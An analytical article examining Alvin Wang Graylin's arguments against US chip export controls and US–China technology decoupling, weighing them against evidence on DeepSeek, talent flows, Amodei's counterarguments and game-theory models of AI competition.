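# Alvin Wang Graylin's criticism of US chip export controls and technology decoupling from China

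## Graylin and the chip controls, 2019 to 2024

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive turned policy writer, argues that the United States weakens its own position by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In his view, the restrictions speed up China's drive for self-reliance in the chips, tools and software it now buys abroad, and deepen mistrust between two governments that ought to be managing the dangers of AI together. He makes the same criticism of decoupling, the wider separation of the two countries' technology industries in trade, investment, research and talent. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), he describes American policy as maximum acceleration at home plus "maximum denial of chips and technology to Beijing", and warns that it may lead to a worse outcome than the threat that prompted it.

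Graylin's parents left China for the Seattle area in the early 1980s, when he was a child, according to Gillam's (2024) article for the University of Washington, *UW ECE alumnus Alvin Graylin envisions our next reality*. He studied electrical engineering at the university. The American chipmaker Intel gave him his first full-time job and in 1994, when he was 23, sent him to China to help found its office there. He told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) that he built up Intel's consumer business in China when a PC there cost about ten times a yearly salary. He later founded four start-ups, including one that answered questions by text message in 2005, and held management jobs at the cybersecurity companies Trend Micro and WatchGuard, according to his China Speakers Bureau biography.

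From 2016 to 2023 Graylin was China president of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets. He moved to the United States in November 2023. The Cipher Brief's profile *Alvin W. Graylin* lists him as a digital fellow at Stanford, a senior fellow at the Asia Society's policy institute and a professor of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington. He therefore has direct experience of the Chinese technology market, including selling chips there. But his years at Intel came long before the controls, and he was running a headset business when they began.

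### How the controls work and how they grew

Under an export control, a company needs a government licence to sell a listed product or technology abroad, and the government can refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips. BIS can require a licence to send a particular product to a particular destination, or it can add a foreign organisation to its Entity List and require a licence for sales to that customer. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item that a foreign company makes with American technology, software or machines can also need an American licence, even if it never enters the United States. This gives the system much of its force, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines.

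BIS began with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. In May 2019 it put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still made the processors Huawei designed, because they had too little American content for the listing to cover them. In May 2020 BIS closed that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools. Huawei could still have switched to other companies' off-the-shelf processors, but BIS covered those too in August 2020. Chinese factories had meanwhile lost access to the best chipmaking equipment. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines were blocked in 2019. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines,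 which print the finest circuit patterns.

On 7 October 2022 BIS went from one company to a whole country. The new rules had three main parts:

- **Chips.** A GPU, the type of chip most used to train and run AI models, now needed a licence for China if it passed two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The thresholds caught the A100 and H100 from Nvidia, the leading maker. The government had told Nvidia on 26 August, six weeks earlier, that both chips needed a licence for China with immediate effect, and the October rules turned that order to one company into a general threshold. Before the August order, Chinese firms outside the Entity List could generally buy the A100 freely; the H100 was not yet on sale.
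- **Chipmaking tools.** A ban on finished chips would have left China free to make its own, so BIS also restricted equipment for factories that could produce processors at 16/14 nanometres or finer (the figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer), along with advanced memory chips.
- **"US persons".** American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support such factories. Know-how travels in engineers' heads, and a rule about shipments does not catch it.

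Nvidia soon had a chip that complied with the limits, the A800, which kept the A100's processing power but had a slower connection to other chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and measured only processing power, both in total and per unit of chip area. The second measure was meant to stop sellers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. The revision also covered more countries through which chips might reach China, and the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed under the new limits but had plenty of fast memory, making it well suited to inference, the running of a trained model. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export the H20 too.

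In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that an AI processor needs beside it, which Chinese firms had still been able to buy abroad. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, including equipment made at American companies' foreign plants or by their foreign competitors, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories.

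Chinese companies could still obtain GPUs through resellers in third countries, or use chips in foreign data centres by remote access, without importing them. The "diffusion" rule of January 2025 therefore required licences for advanced GPUs almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies and partners were largely exempt, most other countries faced quotas, and China remained barred. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

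### The case for the controls

The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small set of technologies. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* reports that officials insisted they wanted to keep China from producing the cutting-edge chips used in weapons and other strategic technologies, not to cripple its chip industry. An analyst similarly told The Wire China that the October 2022 ban applied only to chips for supercomputers and for training advanced AI models in data centres, a small share of what China buys.

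The argument for restricting chips is roughly that a government can withhold them more easily than software or research papers, which can be copied worldwide for free. A GPU is a physical object that very few companies can make. Limiting sales to civilian buyers would be hard to enforce, because under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" the armed forces draw on civilian technology, and American licensing officers have no reliable way to follow a chip after delivery. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, cite the official justification, which pointed to China's rapid progress in supercomputing and its declared intention to lead the world in AI.

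Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the autumn of 2022 that the United States should hold as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and that the older "sliding scale" approach of staying a fixed distance ahead was no longer enough. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden controls partly to a longer-term worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most human cognitive work. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently, then delaying China by even a year or two could be worth losing a great deal of trade.

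On this reasoning, the controls can succeed even while China's chips keep improving, and much of the later dispute is about this point. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, and state media declared the sanctions a failure. Weeks later, Patel and his colleagues also wrote that the controls were clearly failing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, objected that Chinese progress may show that the controls have missed some of their aims, but not that they are strategically useless. Judging that requires an estimate of where Chinese industry would have been without them.

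Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who has written with Graylin and so is not an independent source, gives the critics' reply in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (2026). He points out that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before October 2022, and that no military is known to use a generative AI model that would be decisive in a conflict. He argues that the "yard" was never small, since officials called whole fields from biotechnology to green energy matters of national security, and by his count more than a thousand Chinese firms have joined the Entity List since 2022. The 16/14 nanometre threshold was already outdated when BIS set it, since leading factories were working at 7 and 5. His strongest point may be that the industry lost much of its knowledge of China's progress when the "US persons" rule made American companies pull their staff out of Chinese factories.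 None of these points answers the argument about AGI, which concerns a capability that did not yet exist.

### What Graylin says he saw

In mid-2026, Graylin recalled on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that he was in China when the sanctions on Huawei, chips and EUV machines came in. The next day he talked to friends in the semiconductor business, and every one of them had received a call from the government. Officials asked whether they needed money and offered to help them improve their chips and find customers. Regulations then forced data centres to buy a portion of their chips from domestic makers, he said. This gave companies whose products were three to five years behind, and had hardly sold, revenue to spend on better ones.

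Beijing had been putting money into chips for years, and it set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, well before the Huawei listing. But a lagging chipmaker also needs buyers willing to put up with its product while it improves. American controls can supply some of them, because a data centre that may lose access to Nvidia has a reason to try the local alternative. Yet if Beijing had to force data centres to buy Chinese chips, many of them evidently still preferred foreign ones. In that case, a good part of the effect came from a Chinese policy that Beijing could have adopted anyway. Graylin would presumably answer that the sanctions gave Beijing the motive.

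The story has limits as testimony. Graylin was recalling secondhand events from three to seven years earlier, after more than a year of arguing publicly against the controls. "The next day" cannot refer to all the measures he mentioned, which came in over several years, and he named no company or official. The Council's transcript is machine-made and carries a warning about errors. Triolo describes the same general pattern of coordinated state investment and rapid domestic substitution after the controls, but he is on Graylin's side of the argument. The purchase rules are easier to check than the phone calls, because a quota leaves documents, but Graylin gave no date, percentage or issuing authority for them.

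### What he said at the time

His public statements from those years are mostly about virtual reality. RADII published *Here's How China Will Lead the World Into the Metaverse* on 13 October 2022, six days after BIS issued the sweeping rules, though its conversation with Graylin may have taken place earlier. Graylin predicted that China would be the first country with a nationwide metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds. Chips and American controls do not come up. He expected each region to start with its own walled garden and open it over time, a much more relaxed view of technological separation than in his later writing.

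In 2023 Graylin came closer to the subject in a panel and a talk. Investopia's *De- or Re-Globalization* (2023) summarises the panel and includes a forecast of more trade restrictions, but does not credit it to any one speaker. He gave the talk, titled "From De-globalization to Di-globalization", at AWE Asia, a conference on virtual and augmented reality. The China Speakers Bureau lists only its title, which is too little to count as criticism.

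Graylin's book with the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg, *Our Next Reality*, came out in March 2024. He said in Skarredghost's *A fascinating interview with Alvin Graylin* (2024) that most of it had been finished about nine months earlier, so most of the writing came after the first broad chip controls and before their revision. While promoting the book, he began to talk about an AI race. "If one company or one country wins this race, we all lose," he told Gillam, because the winner would be too tempted to use the technology selfishly. In Voices of VR's *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, recorded in February 2024, he proposed that researchers from China, the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere pool all their computing power to build a single AGI and share the results with everyone.

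That plan is hard to reconcile with denying China chips, but Graylin did not say so. The closest he came was an aside that an AI adviser might tell political leaders not to break off trade with the rest of the world. In July 2024 he gave an interview to the education foundation WISE. According to the episode summary, WISE's *Our Next Reality*, he again called for a global, collaborative approach to AI; the summary does not mention chips. Later that year, in the ACM interview, he did criticise an American measure against Chinese technology, the planned ban on the video app TikTok, which he found "a little bit hypocritical" from a country that stands for free speech.

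His silence on chips is weak evidence of what he privately thought. Until November 2023 he ran a foreign company's business in China, and an executive in that position has good reason to stay out of a dispute between Washington and Beijing. His documented criticism of the chip controls begins with an essay of January 2025, fourteen months after he left China. The book's chapter on geopolitics may contain an earlier remark, but the interviews about the book contain none.

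## January 2025: the argument that the controls backfire

Graylin first made his case against the chip controls in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, an essay he wrote with Paul Triolo. MIT Technology Review (2025) published it on 21 January, the day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers.

Graylin and Triolo first explain why American officials thought they could win. The United States had a much larger supply of advanced GPUs, and according to the "scaling laws", AI models improve steadily as developers train them with more compute. The country with the most chips should therefore have kept the best models. Graylin and Triolo reply that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared", and that Chinese labs were getting near-equal results with a small fraction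 of the compute. The United States had also used "chokepoint" tactics to cut China off from technologies such as advanced chips. They argue that this defeated the purpose of the controls because it led China to work harder to make its own.

This argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a lab can do more with few chips, and the second is that China can learn to make chips itself. As evidence of near-equal results, the essay links to a news story about R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1. DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips, so its success is evidence only for the first claim. If China caught up despite the controls, they failed, but they backfired only if China ended up further ahead than it would have been with free access to American chips.

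The essay ends with seven recommendations. Graylin and Triolo mainly want the two governments to identify and reduce AI threats together, especially misuse by extremist groups, and they want fewer "fences" around technology. They do not say which controls should be lifted. The essay is compatible with letting China buy Nvidia's best GPUs, but also with the much smaller step of adding no more names to the Entity List.

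### Raimondo's "fool's errand"

Graylin and Triolo also cite Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS as President Biden's commerce secretary. They write that she "finally admitted" that using export controls to hold back China's progress in AI and advanced chips was a "fool's errand". In December 2024, in her final weeks in the job, she told the Wall Street Journal, "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). She added that the CHIPS Act, a $53 billion programme for American chip factories and research, "matters more than export controls".

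The full article, available in Nenni's repost, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*, also quotes Raimondo conceding that the controls are "speed bumps" and arguing that the only way to beat China is to stay ahead of it. Her tone was different a year earlier, in December 2023, when she said "We cannot let China get these chips" while asking for more money to enforce the rules (Martin 2023).

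But she still supported the controls. The newspaper paraphrased her as still thinking it important to keep sensitive technologies out of Beijing's hands, and her department had tightened the rules again that month. She also dismissed the Huawei phone of 2023 as "not a very good phone", because its chips were less powerful than American ones. Calling the controls a speed bump implies that they slow China down, so people who wanted to delay China by a year or two on the way to AGI could accept her description and keep the policy. She does not say anywhere in the article that the controls made China stronger, which Graylin and Triolo needed for their argument. She also had a reason to talk up the subsidies, since she ran the programme and the incoming president had called it a bad deal.

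### DeepSeek as the test case

Within days, both sides were using DeepSeek as their main example. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had set up the company in 2023. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024 and built R1 on top of it. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent after R1 came out. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued, much as Graylin did, that the controls might be accelerating China's progress because its engineers were finding ways to use limited compute more efficiently.

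On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in 2026, Graylin said DeepSeek was as much a product of Trump's and Biden's policies as of Xi Jinping's. By his account, Beijing's restrictions on quantitative trading, in which computers buy and sell by mathematical rules, left a hedge fund with a cluster of a thousand GPUs and no use for them, so it went into AI. American visa limits kept top graduates in China, where DeepSeek could hire them. Because DeepSeek could buy only weakened GPUs, it had to find cheaper ways to build models.

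The claim about idle GPUs relies on Graylin's own account. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview that Liang gave in July 2024, puts High-Flyer's reserve at 10,000 A100 chips, ten times Graylin's figure. In the interview, Liang says his work is driven by his ambition to build AGI. The investor Kevin Xu, in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, said the company had run its own data centre since about 2019, and he attributed much of its engineering skill to the fund's need to get the most out of its trading hardware. If he is right, the focus on efficiency predates the October 2022 controls.

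Graylin named mixture of experts and low-precision arithmetic as two techniques that he thinks the chip limits forced on DeepSeek. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them for each piece. If it uses four of 64 experts at a time, the experts do a sixteenth of the arithmetic they would do if all 64 ran, but they can store just as much. Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each number. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed and the data moved, and suitable chips also calculate about twice as fast. It also increases rounding error, which developers have to keep from building up during training.

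DeepSeek is also known for multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model keeps in memory about the text it has already processed. The technique cut this memory to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. All three techniques save money for any developer, with or without export controls. Liang said that multi-head latent attention began with a young researcher studying how earlier designs had evolved, and that a team then spent months making it work. But he also described the general aim as getting stronger models out of limited resources.

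Some of DeepSeek's less famous work is more closely linked to the controls. Xu pointed to DeepSeek's technical papers, which describe carefully balancing the traffic between chips and programming them at a level below CUDA, Nvidia's standard software for its GPUs. DeepSeek reportedly had many H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with a slower connection to other chips. A lab with slow connections has more to gain from managing traffic well. So some of DeepSeek's ingenuity looks like a response to American rules, though its best-known ideas would have been useful without them.

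Liang may since have given Graylin some support. In an unconfirmed transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he said American labs had not learned to control costs "because they don't have to do it". But his July 2024 interview suggests that, after almost two years of controls, scarcity had not yet made Chinese labs in general more efficient than American ones. He estimated then that the best Chinese labs needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones, with a factor of two due to weaker model designs and training and another factor of two due to less efficient use of data.

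### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, answered the "backfire" argument in late January 2025 in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and his company competes with DeepSeek, but the essay discusses the numbers in some detail.

Amodei argued first that V3's cost was normal. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so he expected an equally good model to cost a quarter to a third as much by then. He judged V3 to be worse by another factor of two, so a model eight times cheaper would still have been on trend. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was only five times cheaper. But the fourfold rate was a guess.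 In a 2020 paper, his former team had estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times a year. At that rate, a model as good as V3 should have been only about 3.4 times cheaper, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up a lot since 2020.

Amodei also disputed that DeepSeek was short of chips. The $6 million covered one training run, not the research behind it. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth around $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major American labs had two to three times as many. Having a third to half as many chips would be a real handicap, but hardly the "small fraction" in Graylin and Triolo's essay. The 50,000 figure is uncertain, as Amodei acknowledged. ChinaTalk also reports it, but attributes it to SemiAnalysis's founder,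 Dylan Patel, so it is not independent confirmation.

Amodei's case also depended on which chips DeepSeek had. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when Amodei wrote. H100s had been banned since their release, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had worked largely with chips that the rules had not yet covered, and that the controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovations. He thought the controls were designed to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he expected the most powerful AI to require in 2026 or 2027, not to stop a few tens of thousands.

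Amodei's last argument was about what happens when training gets cheaper. In his invented example, a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If someone then publishes a method that makes training ten times more efficient, the lab with $10 million moves from 40 to 60 per cent, but the lab with $100 million can use the method too and moves from 60 to 80, so the poorer lab improves but stays 20 points behind. The example shows why cheaper training need not make chips less valuable. Amodei expected labs to put the savings into better models, as they had done before. Defenders of the controls sometimes make the stronger claim that efficiency helps most those with the most compute, which the example does not show, since both labs gain 20 points.

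He explained R1's success in a similar way. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, by rewarding them for good answers to practice problems, was so new that a small budget still produced large gains. Several companies could therefore build comparable models until spending on this stage rose into the hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Liang's own remarks on chips are hard to reconcile with Graylin's argument. In a July 2024 interview, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to the leaked 2026 transcript, he also said that China trailed the United States by six to 18 months, mainly for lack of compute rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Chinese media reported that he spoke of reliance on Nvidia too, but Bloomberg could not verify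 the remarks (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript either (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). The 2024 interview is better evidence, because Liang gave it openly and before DeepSeek became a symbol in the dispute.

DeepSeek did show that the early controls had failed to keep every Chinese lab far behind. Even Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were only seven to ten months older. But the controls helped DeepSeek only if it would have done worse with unlimited H100s, and its founder plainly thought it would have done better. Xu expected DeepSeek and other Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's chips at once if Washington relaxed the rules. He also warned against generalising from a lab that was funded by a hedge fund and under no pressure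 to earn money.

### Visas and researchers

Graylin also discussed talent, another part of decoupling, saying on the podcast that none of DeepSeek's team had ever studied or worked in the United States. Liang had made a narrower claim in 2024, that nobody on the team behind an earlier model, V2, had returned from overseas.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American one, most of them for just a year. In their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, which covers seven papers, 145 of 271 researchers had only been at Chinese institutions and 80 had been at an American one. So Graylin's "none"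 is wrong, but more than half of the researchers did fit his description. The American total may be too high, possibly because OpenAlex mixed up some researchers who share a name. The 2025 study lists Liang among those who moved back and forth between the two countries, but the introduction to his 2024 interview contrasts his local background with that of fund managers who had worked abroad.

American policy gave Chinese researchers reasons to stay away. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) write that, from 2018, actual and proposed visa restrictions left many students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yet Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who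 worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in late 2025 and only ten had moved to Chinese ones. The losses seem to be among younger people who never came.

The 47 per cent figure for China's share of top AI researchers comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It covers researchers whose papers were accepted for the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that took about a quarter of submissions, and counts them by where they earned their first degree. China's share was 29 per cent in 2019. But Chinese institutions employed only 28 per cent of the 2022 sample, while American ones employed 42 per cent. At the 2025 conference, nearly 70 per cent of researchers with a Chinese first degree had remained in China, more than double the share in 2019, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in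 AI talent race*.

Visa limits probably explain only part of this. The pandemic closed borders, and Chinese companies began to offer cutting-edge AI work that had hardly existed in China a decade earlier. MacroPolo also found that top researchers everywhere had become less likely to work abroad. In 2019 almost all of India's top researchers had left the country, but by 2022 a fifth were staying, which American suspicion of China cannot explain. Even where visa limits did help DeepSeek recruit, they are a separate policy from the chip controls, and Washington could admit many more Chinese students without selling China more GPUs.

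## Late 2025 to mid-2026: mistrust, the AI race and a call for narrower controls

In January 2025 Graylin's main complaint was that the chip controls pushed China to make its own chips. Over the next year and a half he questioned the belief behind the controls, that the United States and China are in a race that one of them can win. If that belief is wrong, a lead over China and the controls that protect it are worth much less.

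His essay "Beyond Rivalry" appeared in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* in December 2025. He later listed its proposals in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), including a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an agency that would regulate advanced AI much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear technology. The list did not include changes to the chip rules, although a joint centre would presumably need both countries' chips. In April 2026 he and Jon Rosenwasser wrote about the controls in *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, published by The Cipher Brief. "Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race" followed on 1 May, and the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in the middle of the year.

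### Can anyone win?

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to a Lowy Institute essay. Ten years later, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied it to China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage.

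Graylin thinks the advantage "may just be a mirage". He argues that AI improves continuously, with no single threshold at which it makes its owner all-powerful. Rivals copy what the leader builds, and even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He adds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to two or three months while the controls were expanding. Users also switch models quickly, and the top model on the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.

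Graylin argues that armed forces are slow to adopt new models because they must test and approve them first. American certification for classified work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the United States planned its recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. He says a country that built superintelligence first would have to use it untested in an all-out surprise attack or see its advantage fade within weeks or months. But a government could drop its certification rules in an emergency.

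The nuclear comparison also leaves out the main worry of those who believe in a decisive advantage, which is that an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, might help design its successor. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, because each improved system would speed up work on the next. The turnover on Cursor is weak evidence against this, since people still did most of the research behind those models.

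Graylin answered this objection on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He said that new knowledge requires experiments as well as intelligence, and that experiments take time and access to the world. A mind with an IQ of a million that had only ever seen game shows, he argued, would know very little. This is a good reason to doubt sudden breakthroughs in biology or engineering, but a weaker one in AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Progress there would be limited by compute, which would make chips more important. The dispute has become more pressing since he spoke. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated self-improving AI as central to the debate over American technology controls.

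### Two different races

Graylin also argues that the two countries have different goals, with Washington and Silicon Valley chasing AGI while Beijing wants "good enough" AI in as many factories, hospitals and schools as possible. Babic and Wong (2026) likewise call the "AI race" a misnomer in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*.

His main evidence is AI Plus, a plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025. It aims for 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents across six sectors by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. (On the podcast he gave much longer periods of four or five years for the first target and nine or ten for the second.) He also points to the 100 million people who use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao each day, and to the 700 million downloads of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington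 had offered them, which he takes as further proof that it is in no hurry to reach AGI.

A plan to spread AI widely is compatible with wanting to build AGI, and DeepSeek's founder wants to build it. Graylin accepts that one or two Chinese labs may share this goal, but calls them a minority.

The export controls may be part of the reason why the United States and China are, in Graylin's account, running different AI races. A country short of advanced chips has good reason to prefer cheap models and widespread use, whatever it would do with more compute. If scarcity shaped China's priorities, lifting the controls could draw China into the race that Graylin says it is not running.

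### The stag hunt

To explain why the two countries should cooperate, Graylin borrows a game from game theory. Two hunters enter a forest and each decides whether to hunt a stag or hares. Together they can catch a stag, which feeds both for a month. Either can catch hares alone, enough for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In weeks of food for one hunter, the payoffs are:

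| One hunter's choice | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hares | 1 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other hunter will join in, going for the stag brings 4p weeks of food on average. Hares bring one week for certain, so the stag is the better choice only if p is greater than 1/4. If each hunter puts the chance at 20 per cent, both go after hares and eat for a week, although both would have preferred the stag and neither wished the other harm.

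So mistrust alone can end cooperation, and the chip controls could add to it. A Chinese government that takes them as proof that Washington wants to hold China back will lower its estimate of p. The threshold of one quarter is fairly low, but it depends on the payoffs. If a failed hunt also lost the hunter four weeks of food, to represent the other side gaining a military edge in the meantime, p would have to exceed 5/8.

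Graylin uses the stag hunt, a model from game theory, to argue that the United States is in the worst position, pursuing superintelligence alone while China spreads the AI it already has. He wants both countries to spread existing AI first, then pursue superintelligence together once they know more about managing its dangers.

But the game assumes that catching the stag takes two hunters. If the United States can build superintelligence alone, its payoff for hunting the stag without China rises from the zero in the table to four or more. It should then pursue superintelligence whatever China does, so the game is no longer a stag hunt. Graylin gives little reason to think that building superintelligence requires both countries, and his claim that rivals "can and will replicate" AGI suggests that each could do it alone.

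He also changed what the stag stands for. In May it was superintelligence that "promises permanent dominance", but a month later, in *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin described it as "safe and aligned AGI". The second version is more convincing, because one country's caution achieves little if the other is reckless. But each country would then have a third choice that the game doesn't include, which is to build an unsafe system alone.

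### Would repetition help?

Graylin thinks Washington wrongly treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1. Unlike in a stag hunt, trust does not solve the problem, because even a country certain that the other will hold back does better by racing.

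Graylin objects that this describes a single round, whereas real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the other does. Repetition does change the result. If each country stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated, cheating gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 in every later round, so countries that expect more than one further round on average do better by cooperating. But a decisive strategic advantage would end the game, and the country that gained it would face no later losses. The argument from repetition therefore works only if Graylin is already right that nobody can gain such an advantage.

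Graylin overstates the case when he calls tit-for-tat "mathematically optimal" in a repeated game. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. This approach won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but no strategy is best against every opponent. Against a player who always cooperates, constant cheating earns 5 points a round and tit-for-tat only 3. Two tit-for-tat players can also get stuck in a cycle of retaliation after misreading a single move, which is a real danger when neither government can see what the other's labs are training. Tit-for-tat also includes punishment, so a defender of the chip controls could call them the American response to something China did.

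Graylin suggests modelling commerce as a repeated stag hunt and national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though GPUs belong to both domains.

### What he concedes and what he asks for

The 2026 essays are more specific than the January 2025 essay about which controls should go, and they concede more. The Cipher Brief article acknowledges that the controls may have slowed China's training of new frontier models. In "Misdiagnosing", Graylin writes that export controls "serve legitimate national security purposes" and that officials may have intelligence the public cannot see. Restrictions on chipmaking tools had a "near-term effect" on Huawei and on SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer, although he thinks they also sped up the development of Chinese alternatives. In a war, some controls might provide time to prepare the economy, coordinate with allies and strengthen the armed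 forces.

These are large concessions, because if controls can slow a rival for a few years, the dispute is over the benefits and drawbacks of that delay, which could differ between chips and the machines that make them. Graylin was much less guarded on the podcast, saying that "every fence that we've erected" had taught China to climb better.

He asks for three policy changes. The first is to narrow the controls to genuine military threats and weapons that could cause mass casualties. The second is to replace the arms race with an "innovation race" modelled on the Space Race, in which American labs would release more open-weight models and accept reasonable safety rules. The third is to hold regular talks on AI safety, both with China alone and among larger groups of countries.

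The Space Race is an odd model, because a month earlier Graylin and Rosenwasser had used it as an example of the Cold War thinking that Washington should give up. Narrowing the controls would also be difficult in practice, because the same GPU can train a shopping assistant or a system that plans air strikes, so a rule about products cannot separate civilian from military use. A rule about customers would require BIS to track chips after delivery, a long-standing problem that Graylin does not explain how to solve.

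His definition of the dangerous category also shifts. The C in CBRNE, the abbreviation he uses, normally stands for "chemical", as it does in his June essay, but in May he wrote "cyber" instead. If cyberattacks count, the yard is not small, because a general-purpose model that writes excellent code may also be good at breaking into computers.

His case for narrower controls is stronger in biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only 93 million parameters by his count and runs on a laptop, so denying someone a data centre will not stop them from using it. He would instead control the machines that make biological molecules. Nearly all of these machines come from the United States or China, he says, and the two countries could have manufacturers block known dangerous sequences. This would need Chinese cooperation to work.

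### A lead as time for safety

Supporters of the controls have a safety argument of their own. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its AI safer. Without a lead, he feared, any slowdown would let China overtake. He thought export controls were probably the best way to create that lead, though he admitted the plan might be futile. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on behalf of Amodei's company, Anthropic, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

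A six-month pause would reduce a two-year US lead to eighteen months. If the lead is only two or three months, as Graylin estimates, the same pause would put the United States three or four months behind. He would see such a small lead as a sign that the export controls have failed, while Amodei could see it as a reason to tighten them.

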